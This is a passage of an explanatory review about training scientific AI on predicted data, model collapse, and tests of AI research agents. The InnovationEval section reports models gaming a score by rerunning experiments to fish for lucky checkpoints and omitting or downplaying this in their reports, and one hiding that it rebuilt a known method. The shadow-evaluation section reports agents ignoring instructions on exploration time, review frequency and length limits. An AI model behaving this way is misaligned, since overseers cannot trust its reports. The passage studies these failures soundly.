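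In *Learning inverse folding from millions of predicted structures*, Hsu and colleagues (2022) used predictions of this kind for a different task. Inverse folding means finding a sequence of amino acids that would fold into a given protein shape, which is useful for designing new proteins. Only about 16,000 measured structures were suitable for training, so they added AlphaFold 2 predictions for 12 million sequences. On shapes unlike those it had trained on, their model chose the same amino acid as the natural protein 51% of the time, almost ten percentage points better than earlier methods.

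Predicting a protein's sequence from its shape makes good use of imperfect predictions. AlphaFold supplied the input shape, but the target sequence came from a real protein, so the target was still correct when the predicted shape was slightly wrong. A structure predictor trained on the same data would have the predicted shape as its target and would learn to repeat the error.

Abramson and colleagues, who described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in 2024, trained it partly on structures predicted by a version of AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 builds a structure by starting from random atom positions and gradually refining them, and this method tended to invent compact shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 draws those parts as long loose loops. So that AlphaFold 3 would do the same, the developers added the older model's predictions to its training data, which greatly reduced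 the number of invented shapes. The loops are also inaccurate pictures of what those parts do in a cell, but people had learned to read this error as a sign of disorder.

Other inherited errors are harder to notice. AlphaFold 2 usually gives one shape per protein, although many proteins switch between shapes as they work. A model trained only on these predictions would have few examples of switching, even if the training data covered millions of proteins. Keeping only high-confidence predictions adds another bias, because AlphaFold tends to assign lower confidence to proteins with few known relatives. The filtered dataset will contain relatively few of the unusual proteins that biologists know least about.

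Physical simulations are a related source of training data. OMol25 is a collection of computed molecular configurations with up to 350 atoms each. Berkeley Lab reports that it took six billion processor hours to produce, which would keep 1,000 ordinary laptops running for more than 50 years. The information in this data comes from the equations of quantum mechanics, which physicists have tested in many experiments. The simulations work out some of the equations' consequences, and a model trained on the results learns to estimate those consequences much faster. It also learns any errors caused by approximations in the simulations.

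Calculated datasets also need to cover a wide range of atomic arrangements. NCCR MARVEL's *A new reference model for machine-learning–driven materials discovery* notes that for years most of them contained almost only stable, low-energy structures. Atoms in a realistic simulation spend much of their time in other arrangements, so researchers have started to build more varied collections. Calculating more structures is cheaper than making more measurements, and it helps whenever the known equations are accurate enough, but it can't reveal an effect that the equations leave out.

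### Model collapse

AlphaFold 2 trained on one round of its own predictions alongside measured structures. Repeating the process without real data can ruin a model, a problem known as *model collapse*.

A bell curve is enough to show how this happens. Suppose a researcher takes 100 real measurements from a bell curve and fits a new curve to them by calculating their average and their variance, a measure of how spread out they are. The researcher then draws 100 numbers from the fitted curve, discards the original measurements, fits another curve to the new numbers, and keeps repeating the process.

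A sample's average usually differs a little from the average of the curve it came from. The numbers are closer to their own average than to the curve's, so their variance tends to be slightly too small. For *n* numbers, the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*) times the variance of the curve. With 100 numbers per generation, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

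Shrinking variance affects rare values most. On the original curve, a value at least three standard deviations above the average comes up about once in 740 draws. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the average stays the same, that drops to about once in three million. A scientific model could similarly lose information about unusual proteins or materials while remaining good at typical ones.

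The 37% is an average over many repetitions, and a few runs with unusually high variance raise it. In half of the runs, the variance falls below about 13% of its original value. Statisticians often correct the variance estimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100. This keeps the expected variance constant, but the median still falls to about 36%. Random errors accumulate from one generation to the next, and no new measurements correct them.

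Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with a paper in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated this for several generations. By the ninth, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this literature, summarises their finding as a loss of rare events and a marked narrowing of the model's behaviour. The damage was much smaller when Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round of training.

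Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers rarely throw away their old data. In their experiments with language models, image models and models of molecules, keeping all the earlier data and adding the new output to it prevented collapse. The bell curve behaves the same way. If we add 100 numbers in each generation and fit the next curve to all the numbers so far, the new numbers make up a shrinking share of the total. The expected variance then falls by only 1%/*k*² in generation *k*, which is 1% in the first generation, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total loss stays below about 1.6%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same π²/6 limit for the growth of errors in a simple regression model.

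| Generation | Expected variance if we discard old data | Expected variance if we keep all data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

Keeping the data prevents collapse, but after 100 generations only the first 100 of our 10,000 numbers are real measurements. Averaging all 10,000 gives a worse estimate of the true average than averaging those 100, with an expected squared error more than 60% larger.

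Whether this counts as collapse depends on the comparison. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Our 10,000 numbers fail badly by that standard, because 10,000 real measurements would have given an expected squared error about 160 times smaller. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) asks only whether performance on new test cases gets worse, and by that more forgiving standard the result is only slightly bad.

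Differences like this explain some of the apparent disagreement in 2026. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for a bell curve if each generation replaces all the real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the result qualitatively. *Context Collapse* cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Both can be true, since the first result is about whether errors grow without limit and the second is about whether more data keeps helping. For example, if one entry in every 1,000 is a prediction that is 10 units too high, the average of the whole dataset will be 0.01 units too high no matter how large it gets. That error doesn't grow, but beyond a certain point, collecting more of the same mixture won't make the average more accurate.

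Other results depend on the type of model. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model that received only 10% fresh data in each round became more spread out over time, the opposite of what happened to the bell curve. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews settings in which synthetic data was harmful, harmless or beneficial. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even keeping all the old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, as Barzilai and Shamir showed in 2025. It also studies a risk that is especially relevant to science, where researchers often narrow down a long list of possible causes, such as thousands of genes, before they fit a model. If they do this with machine-made data, they may remove a real cause.

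Researchers broadly agree that real data should stay in the training mixture. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps repeated training stable, but the share needed varies too much between models for a general rule.

Filtering can help or make things much worse. If we keep only numbers within two standard deviations of the average, which discards the most unusual 5%, the variance falls by about 23% in one generation. If we also discard the old data, only about 7% of the variance is left after ten generations. A filter for correctness wouldn't do this, but a filter based on a model's confidence might, because confidence partly measures how familiar something looks. AlphaFold's filter was safe enough for one round of training that also included measured structures. Repeating it for ten rounds with few new measurements would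 be much riskier for unusual proteins.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* describes a safer method. In each round, a model generates many new questions, software selects those that target its current weaknesses, and a strong, verified source supplies the answers. Developers then retrain the original base model on these questions and answers plus all the earlier verified data, so that errors in one version's training don't pass directly to the next. For a scientific model, the questions could be proposed experiments, and a laboratory could supply the answers. The laboratory would run the experiments whose outcomes the model predicted with the least confidence, whereas AlphaFold's developers kept its high-confidence predictions.

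### What went wrong at A-Lab

A laboratory provides good answers only if someone interprets its measurements correctly. The dispute over A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in California that reported dozens of new compounds, was mostly about the interpretation of its measurements.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) describes how A-Lab tried to make 58 compounds that earlier calculations had predicted to be stable. Models trained on published papers suggested recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and took X-ray measurements. Software then compared the measured X-ray patterns with those expected from the target compounds. If too little of a target had formed, another program suggested a new recipe. The paper reports that the laboratory made 41 of the 58 compounds in 17 days.

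Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the automated fits between measured and expected X-ray patterns were poor. More fundamentally, the predictions ignored disorder. Suppose a target contains two metals in a regular alternating pattern, and chemists already know a material with the same ingredients in which the two metals are mixed at random. The strong peaks in the two X-ray patterns can be in almost the same places, and only some weak extra peaks may reveal the regular arrangement. Software that considers only the regular version can easily mistake the known material for the new one. Leeman and colleagues thought this had probably happened with about two-thirds of the reported successes.

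Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that people could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The project did show that robots can make and measure many inorganic powders with little help, but this is a smaller achievement than discovering 41 materials, and the difference is crucial when the results are used as training data.

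If developers trained a model on A-Lab's original list, about 27 of the 41 examples would present a predicted compound as real and as the product of a recipe that actually makes something else. The errors would also favour existing predictions, because the software checked the samples against the compounds that earlier calculations had predicted. A later model could then assign more confidence to those predictions without any new evidence for them.

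The X-ray patterns were real measurements, but the software's identifications of the samples were predictions. Leeman and colleagues could find the errors only because the patterns were available. Laboratories can therefore limit the damage by storing the raw measurements and recording which program interpreted them, so that others can redo the analysis and correct the training data. Software that interprets measurements can be wrong, and King lists automated error among the dangers of AI scientists, though he points out that nature, unlike people in business or politics, doesn't try to deceive the investigator.

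### Laboratories built to produce training data

Materials science has much less reliable data than protein science, which gives developers a strong incentive to rely on predictions. SuperCon, a leading database of superconductors, lists about 2,000 materials after decades of work, according to *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵, 2026). An AI agent called ElementsClaw screened 2.4 million crystal structures in 28 hours of GPU time and predicted 68,000 possible superconductors. Researchers made four of them and confirmed that they superconduct, though only at 6.5 degrees above absolute zero or lower. Adding all 68,000 to the training data would mean using 34 predictions for every material in SuperCon, and four successes are very weak evidence that the other predictions are correct.

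Many predicted materials may also be impossible to make. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, AI models search for materials that conduct heat well but not electricity, which could help cool stacked computer chips. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four materials per run that passed the computational checks. Across the seven models tested, only one material had a plausible route for making it.

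Periodic Labs, in Menlo Park, California, built its own laboratory to fill this gap. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on a DeepMind project that predicted large numbers of stable crystals. Fedus argues that AlphaFold worked because biologists had spent decades measuring proteins, as 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) reports. He thinks published data on materials is much worse. Two groups can do the same experiment and reach different conclusions. A sentence such as "we synthesised this material" leaves out a huge number of choices, and failed attempts hardly appear in the data.

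Leaving failed experiments out of the training data can make a model's predictions wrong. Suppose chemists try to make a material 90 times at 900 °C and succeed eight times, then try 10 times at 700 °C and succeed twice. The success rates are about 9% and 20%, so 700 °C looks more promising, though two successes are weak evidence. If the chemists publish only their 10 successes, a model can't be trained on these rates, and 900 °C looks better because it produced eight of the 10.

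A failed experiment is useful only if the record explains what someone was trying to do. Periodic wants to capture the hypothesis, method and result together. It tried having scientists wear cameras in the laboratory, but they didn't much like it, so it switched to voice recordings and uploaded notebooks. Zitnik recommends a similar record for biomedicine, kept by AI, that links each result to the hypothesis behind it.

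In September 2026 Periodic released its first model, Neon, which interprets X-ray patterns of the kind A-Lab's software had misread. The task is difficult because laboratory samples often contain several substances whose patterns overlap. Neon has about a trillion parameters and was trained on scientific papers, computer code and a few months of experiments from Periodic's laboratory. It solved 55.3% of FrontierXRD, a set of 134 difficult problems that Periodic selected, according to 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 solved about 40%. GPT-6 Astra also did worse than Neon and cost about $7 per problem, compared with a little over $4 for Neon.

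Periodic also tested the models on 198 easier problems from chemical systems that it had removed from Neon's training data. Neon still outperformed the other leading models, so it had probably learned something general about reading X-ray patterns rather than just memorising familiar materials.

The experiments' contribution to this result is less clear. All the models used the same scaffold, a set of scientific tools that Periodic had built, so the tools alone can't explain Neon's lead. At a similar cost per problem, though, Periodic's scaffold had 3.8 times the success rate of one based on Claude Code with standard X-ray tools. Neon also had specialised training on papers and code, which could account for part of its advantage. Periodic could isolate the effect of the experiments by training a second copy of Neon on everything except the laboratory data and giving both copies the same problems.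 Even a large difference would concern only one step of research, since FrontierXRD tests whether a model can work out what a sample contains, not whether it can decide what to make next.

Lila Sciences has a broader aim, covering biology and chemistry as well as materials. Lila says it uses reinforcement learning on both simulations and laboratory experiments, with hundreds of thousands of AI-driven experiments at its first site. It plans to connect more sites so that every experiment becomes training data for the whole system. Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center* (2026) describes sample plates floating along tracks between instruments, and says the company hopes to build dark warehouses of equipment that run day and night. The number of experiments shows that Lila can produce data on a large scale, but its descriptions don't include a comparison like the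 one Neon needs, between otherwise identical models trained with and without the experimental results.

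## How well do current agents carry out a whole research project?

An agent that can reproduce figures or read X-ray patterns may still be unable to take a project from a question to a tested conclusion. Researchers have tested agents on whole projects in four main ways: sending their papers to peer review, comparing their methods with published ones, asking people who had studied the same question to grade their work, and checking whether they could rediscover a method they had never seen. The most detailed tests are all in machine learning, where an agent can run every experiment on a computer.

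### Sending papers to peer review

The AI Scientist, the agent that takes machine learning research from idea to manuscript, works in four phases, which Clune and his colleagues describe:

1. The user names an area of machine learning, and the system builds up an archive of ideas. For each idea, it writes a title, a reason to pursue it and a plan for the experiments. It then searches a database of papers and drops ideas that are too similar to existing work.
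2. It runs the experiments, starting either from code that people supply or from code it writes itself. In the second case it tries many versions of the program, like branches of a tree. It gets a basic version working, tunes the settings, carries out the planned experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. The best version from each stage becomes the starting point for the next.
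3. It fills in a blank conference template section by section, using its notes and graphs, and spends 20 rounds looking for papers to cite.
4. A language model called the Automated Reviewer writes five reviews and then combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

The team gave the system the theme of a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and submitted three of the papers it produced. The workshop focused on ideas that hadn't worked. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. Only one of the three papers scored above the average acceptance threshold. It reported a negative result and received scores of 6, 7 and 6. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned.

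The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three papers of average quality for the workshop would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³). The result therefore shows that the system could write a paper of workshop standard in early 2025, but it is weak evidence of how often it could do so. The team judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference.

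People also did some of the selecting. They kept the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the final three papers for their fit with the theme, working code and correct formatting. They didn't edit the papers, and Clune and his colleagues point out that without any selection the system would still have produced the same three, along with many others and at greater cost. But finding the good papers among many is part of research too.

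*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons to be careful with peer review. NeurIPS, another leading conference, has twice had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. The company Intology reported that its agent Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a language-technology conference. That acceptance is more impressive, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

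Human reviewers are scarce, so Clune and his colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to compare versions of their system. Its scores for the papers rose with newer models and with more computation. They tested the reviewer on human-written papers from 2025, which it could not have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. But the Automated Reviewer was more lenient. It accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers, and rejected 17% of the papers it should have accepted, compared with 52% for the human reviewers.

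The difference matters for filtering training data. In the filtering formula, acceptance by the human reviewers multiplies the ratio of good papers to bad ones by 0.48/0.17, or about 2.8, while acceptance by the Automated Reviewer multiplies it by 0.83/0.52, or about 1.6. If one paper in ten is good, 24% of the papers that the human reviewers accept will be good, compared with 15% of those that the Automated Reviewer accepts.

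### Beating published methods

A developer can avoid some of these problems by checking whether an agent's method works better than a published one. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google agent that takes the problem from a paper from a leading conference and tries to improve on the paper's results.

ScientistTwo divides the work among specialised agents. One lists the limitations of the published method, and another proposes ideas for overcoming them, which the system ranks by novelty. A coding agent reproduces the published method on a small part of the benchmark, the set of tests used to evaluate that method, so that trying out the new ideas takes less compute. A critic then decides whether to discard each idea, send it back for tuning or approve it for the full benchmark. In later rounds, the system develops new ideas from its successes and failures, and also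 tries some untested ideas from the original list to avoid narrowing its search too early.

After choosing the best idea, ScientistTwo removes components one at a time to see which produce the improvement. It then writes a paper, a simulated reviewer criticises the paper, and another agent runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms. A final reviewer can send the whole project back for more work.

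Nam and colleagues tested ScientistTwo on 107 problems in fields such as robotics, privacy and game theory. It beat the published results on 86 of them (80%), with an average relative improvement of 25.2%. This is good evidence that an agent can improve existing methods across a wide range of topics without anyone steering it along the way.

However, ScientistTwo started from published papers that each supplied a problem worth solving, suitable datasets, a measure of success and a method to build on. Each paper had also shown that progress on its problem was possible, which the original researchers had to find out for themselves. Relative improvements can also sound larger than they are. For example, cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is a 50% improvement. And because the agents tune an idea on the same full benchmark that decides whether it has succeeded, some ideas will pass partly through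 luck. Tests on fresh data would show how much of the improvement remains.

A fixed measure also doesn't capture whether the result is interesting. A method can be slightly more accurate because someone tuned it more carefully, without anyone learning anything about the problem. Reviewers are supposed to notice this, but the reviewers here were automated. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave ScientistTwo's papers a higher average score than accepted ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025 papers. One of ScientistTwo's papers got 6.5 from this reviewer and 8.0 from another automated one.

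*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested the Stanford reviewer on papers by research agents and concluded that it "cannot be trusted in isolation". Reviews that also considered the material behind each paper revealed three kinds of failure. ScientistTwo poses a further problem because it revises each paper until its own simulated reviewer is satisfied. After dozens of rounds with one language model, a paper may appeal to another for the same superficial reasons.

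### Asking the people who know the question best

In what Kirgis and colleagues call a *shadow evaluation*, an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper about it. The original authors then grade the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues chose them because they wanted judges who had spent months on the same question and would notice a superficial answer. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, because the original paper isn't public yet.

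The research questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how to control a chatbot's personality precisely. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ too much from what such a model was prepared for. The papers' original authors wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches. For each question, an agent had six days, full access to the web, processors for experiments and $3,000 for calls to its language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which ran in a scaffold called OpenClaw.

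The engineering went well. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news story from *Nature*, the system ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck on errors or needing human help with the code. It also detected its own fabrications and didn't cheat to raise its scores.

The papers were another matter. The authors rejected both, and were confident about it.

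| Criterion | Chatbot personality | Changes in tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The relatively high mark for originality fits what the researchers found when they spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs. The agents started with good ideas, some very close to the human authors' own. But they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on the ideas when the results were poor. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. The researcher with the plastic-digesting enzyme would have made a similar mistake if she had ruled out both her explanations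 after the first failed plate, without running a control.

The agents also handled criticism badly. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the problems that the human authors later raised and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so their conclusions kept getting narrower while the weak experiments stayed in the paper.

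Both also stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent and hours remaining, although their papers didn't meet their own standard for success. They ignored instructions about how long to explore and how often to ask for reviews. They also ignored the length limit, so neither paper would have qualified for submission.

Some experts told *Nature* that the scaffold, OpenClaw, had too few guardrails and that a stricter one would solve part of the problem. To check whether the scaffold was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI built for its own models. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so they probably weren't specific to OpenClaw. But both scaffolds left the agent to organise its own time. ScientistTwo's scaffold requires new experiments in response to criticism, which these agents failed to run. It would be interesting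 to see how such a system fared with the same judges.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, report that their co-authors disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lack creativity, while others think they stick to an early conclusion and can't make use of feedback. The second problem sounds easier to fix, for example by making an agent start again from its original list of ideas every day.

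Two projects are a very small sample, since an agent that succeeded half the time would fail at both one time in four. Two failures only just rule out a true success rate of 78% at the usual 95% level, because (1 − 0.78)² is about 0.05. These conferences also reject most human papers. The low marks and the logs are therefore much better evidence than the count of two failures.

The judges could also have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for taking a side in the debate about whether AI will soon improve itself, and they recruited collaborators who don't all share their views. They have released the expert reviews so that others can judge them, and the agent's full logs for the one project whose original paper is now public.

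### Rediscovering a method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combined an open search with a numerical score in a test called InnovationEval. An agent has to invent a machine learning technique as good as one that people recently invented and that the agent has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results for one technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes.

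GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access, and a strong existing training method to improve on. Each had to come up with ideas, implement them, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

Sol found a method that, on a generous reading, gave 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time, and counted only the parts of Sol's work that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol knew about. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

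Both models exaggerated what they had achieved. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and took advantage of those that scored higher by chance. Even if a method is useless, when its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the average. The models' records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report omitted them.

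The reports also described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that they had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Hardly any of this was literally false, but a person would have had to check all of it before relying on the results. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the agents added many caveats. One possible reason for the difference is that InnovationEval gave the agents a number to raise.

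Epoch also tested newer models that became available while it was completing the work. They had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their results can't show whether they could have invented the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its report, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 still fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the original paper. So the agents had trouble making even a known idea work, which is a little surprising given how smoothly the engineering went in the shadow evaluations. Getting code to run is apparently much easier than getting a delicate training method to perform as its inventors reported.

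SDPO is a hard comparison because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours wouldn't have found anything as good. Sol's score of 15% therefore doesn't mean it is 15% as good as a typical researcher. To compare Sol with typical researchers, Epoch would have to give human teams the same starting point and budget.

### Time horizons and judgement

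These tests are expensive, so there are few of them, and they give only a rough idea of how fast agents are improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a measure that is easier to repeat. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. They then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. In its simplest form the curve is

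P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*]

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose *h* is four hours and *b* is 1. The model then succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is four hours, but its 80% time horizon is only one hour.

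METR estimated in 2025 that time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold in a year. For more recent models, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth in a year. The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it.

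Two reanalyses help show which parts of the trend to trust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. A systematic error could multiply or divide all the horizons by 2.3, but that wouldn't affect how fast they grow, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A steady line on METR's graph therefore doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in ability, because going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

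A larger problem is that most of METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, addresses this by adding some tasks that depend on judgement, as well as much longer ones. Results on the longer tasks continue the exponential trend, according to Newsroom America, but the models did worse where judgement mattered. In one task, they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

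Agents are improving at these tasks too. By METR's standards, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year ago were clearly below it. A test can presumably meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to use. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends in this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

Real projects seem to be more like the second group of tasks. OpenAI reported the same week that its models do less well on work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference. He estimated the models' METR horizons from their scores on other benchmarks, and found that at 80% reliability they were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A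 factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon for real work also doubled every four months, it would be about 20 months behind. Naam thinks it is growing more slowly and the gap is widening. His figure partly reflects the conversion between benchmarks, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

### Designing an experiment and choosing a question

"Judgement" covers several skills, and agents are much better at some than at others. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures one of these skills, how well a model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem. It uses eight private machine learning problems. The model decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming. The score depends on how much computation a model needs to match the best of at least two human experts.

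Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be anywhere from slight to very large. A small difference in results can also produce a large difference in efficiency. If an expert's score rises by five points each time the computation doubles, a model that is six points ahead counts as 2.3 times as efficient. This may be why models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, while their final scores have not improved any faster than they used to.

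TasteVal doesn't test the separate skill of choosing a problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but they mostly failed to come up with better questions. This is only one researcher in one field, but it agrees with the results from machine learning, where agents can now be very good at finding an efficient way to answer someone else's question.

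Epoch's staff found similarly mixed results when they tried using AI to do their own jobs, which include planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements on average. When one of their colleagues had tried this earlier, AI failed at every task. This is impressive progress, but a project plan that misses a third of its requirements may still need a person to rewrite it.

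### Why the tests disagree

At face value, the results are hard to reconcile. One agent beat published research four times out of five, while others couldn't get a passing mark or match a single paper.

| Test | What people supplied | Who or what judged the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist at a workshop | A broad theme and a choice of the best papers | Workshop reviewers | One of three papers above the threshold |
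| ScientistTwo | A published problem, method and benchmark | Benchmark scores and automated reviewers | Better results on 86 of 107 problems |
| Shadow evaluations | An open question | Authors of unpublished papers on the same question | Both papers rejected |
| InnovationEval | A goal, a baseline and a way to measure progress | Gain compared with SDPO | 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, no improvement for Claude Fable 5 |

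A fixed measure of success clearly helps, because an agent can try many ideas and keep whatever raises the score. It can't do this with an open question, where it has to decide what would count as an answer. But InnovationEval also had a fixed measure, and the agents still did badly. Much of the contrast with ScientistTwo comes from how much improvement each test required. ScientistTwo succeeded if it improved on a published method at all, while Epoch required an improvement as large as that of a successful human paper. Sol improved slightly on its baseline, so it might have passed by ScientistTwo's standard.

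The judges differed at least as much. A paper that scores well with an automated reviewer could easily get a 2 from someone who has worked on the question for months. Nam and colleagues could test this with little effort by asking the researchers who wrote, say, ten of the 107 original papers to grade ScientistTwo's attempts. If they were impressed, that would be stronger evidence than any number of automated reviews.

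ScientistTwo's scaffold also requires it to follow a fixed series of checks, which makes it hard to skip an experiment or ignore a reviewer. The agents in the shadow evaluations were able to do both, and did. As with Robin, a fixed sequence works well when the steps are much the same each time, but it may be less helpful when an agent has to work out what kind of project it is doing.

Some of the disagreement also comes from the age of the models. The AI Scientist's workshop papers date from early 2025, and the shadow evaluations used Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the Opus 5.5 that beat the experts in TasteVal. Some of the failures in the logs may already be less common. But even newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, couldn't fully match SDPO despite knowing about it.

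Agents in machine learning now work fairly well at level 3 of King's levels of autonomy, where a system runs its own experiments within a question that people have set. ScientistTwo does this over a far wider range of problems than Adam could. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed at level 4, which requires a system to form its own sub-questions and run a programme of research. They could produce the sub-questions, but they couldn't tell a bad idea from a good idea that had been badly tested. They also need someone to check their reports, which is a serious limitation for a system that is supposed to work without routine supervision.

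Agents are probably further from carrying out a whole research project in other sciences than in machine learning, since a chemist or biologist can't rerun an experiment hundreds of times in a week. The gap in machine learning may shrink quickly, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to find out by repeating their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If they keep the same scaffold for some runs and improve it for others, they should also be able to tell whether any progress comes from better models or better scaffolds.

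## Are current AI systems helping to build their successors?

AI systems can help people build their successors by doing some of the work, even if nobody has built an autonomous scientist. How much this help matters depends on which jobs AI does and whether models improve faster as a result. The best evidence comes from AI companies, where much of the research consists of writing and running software.

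### What Anthropic reports about its own work

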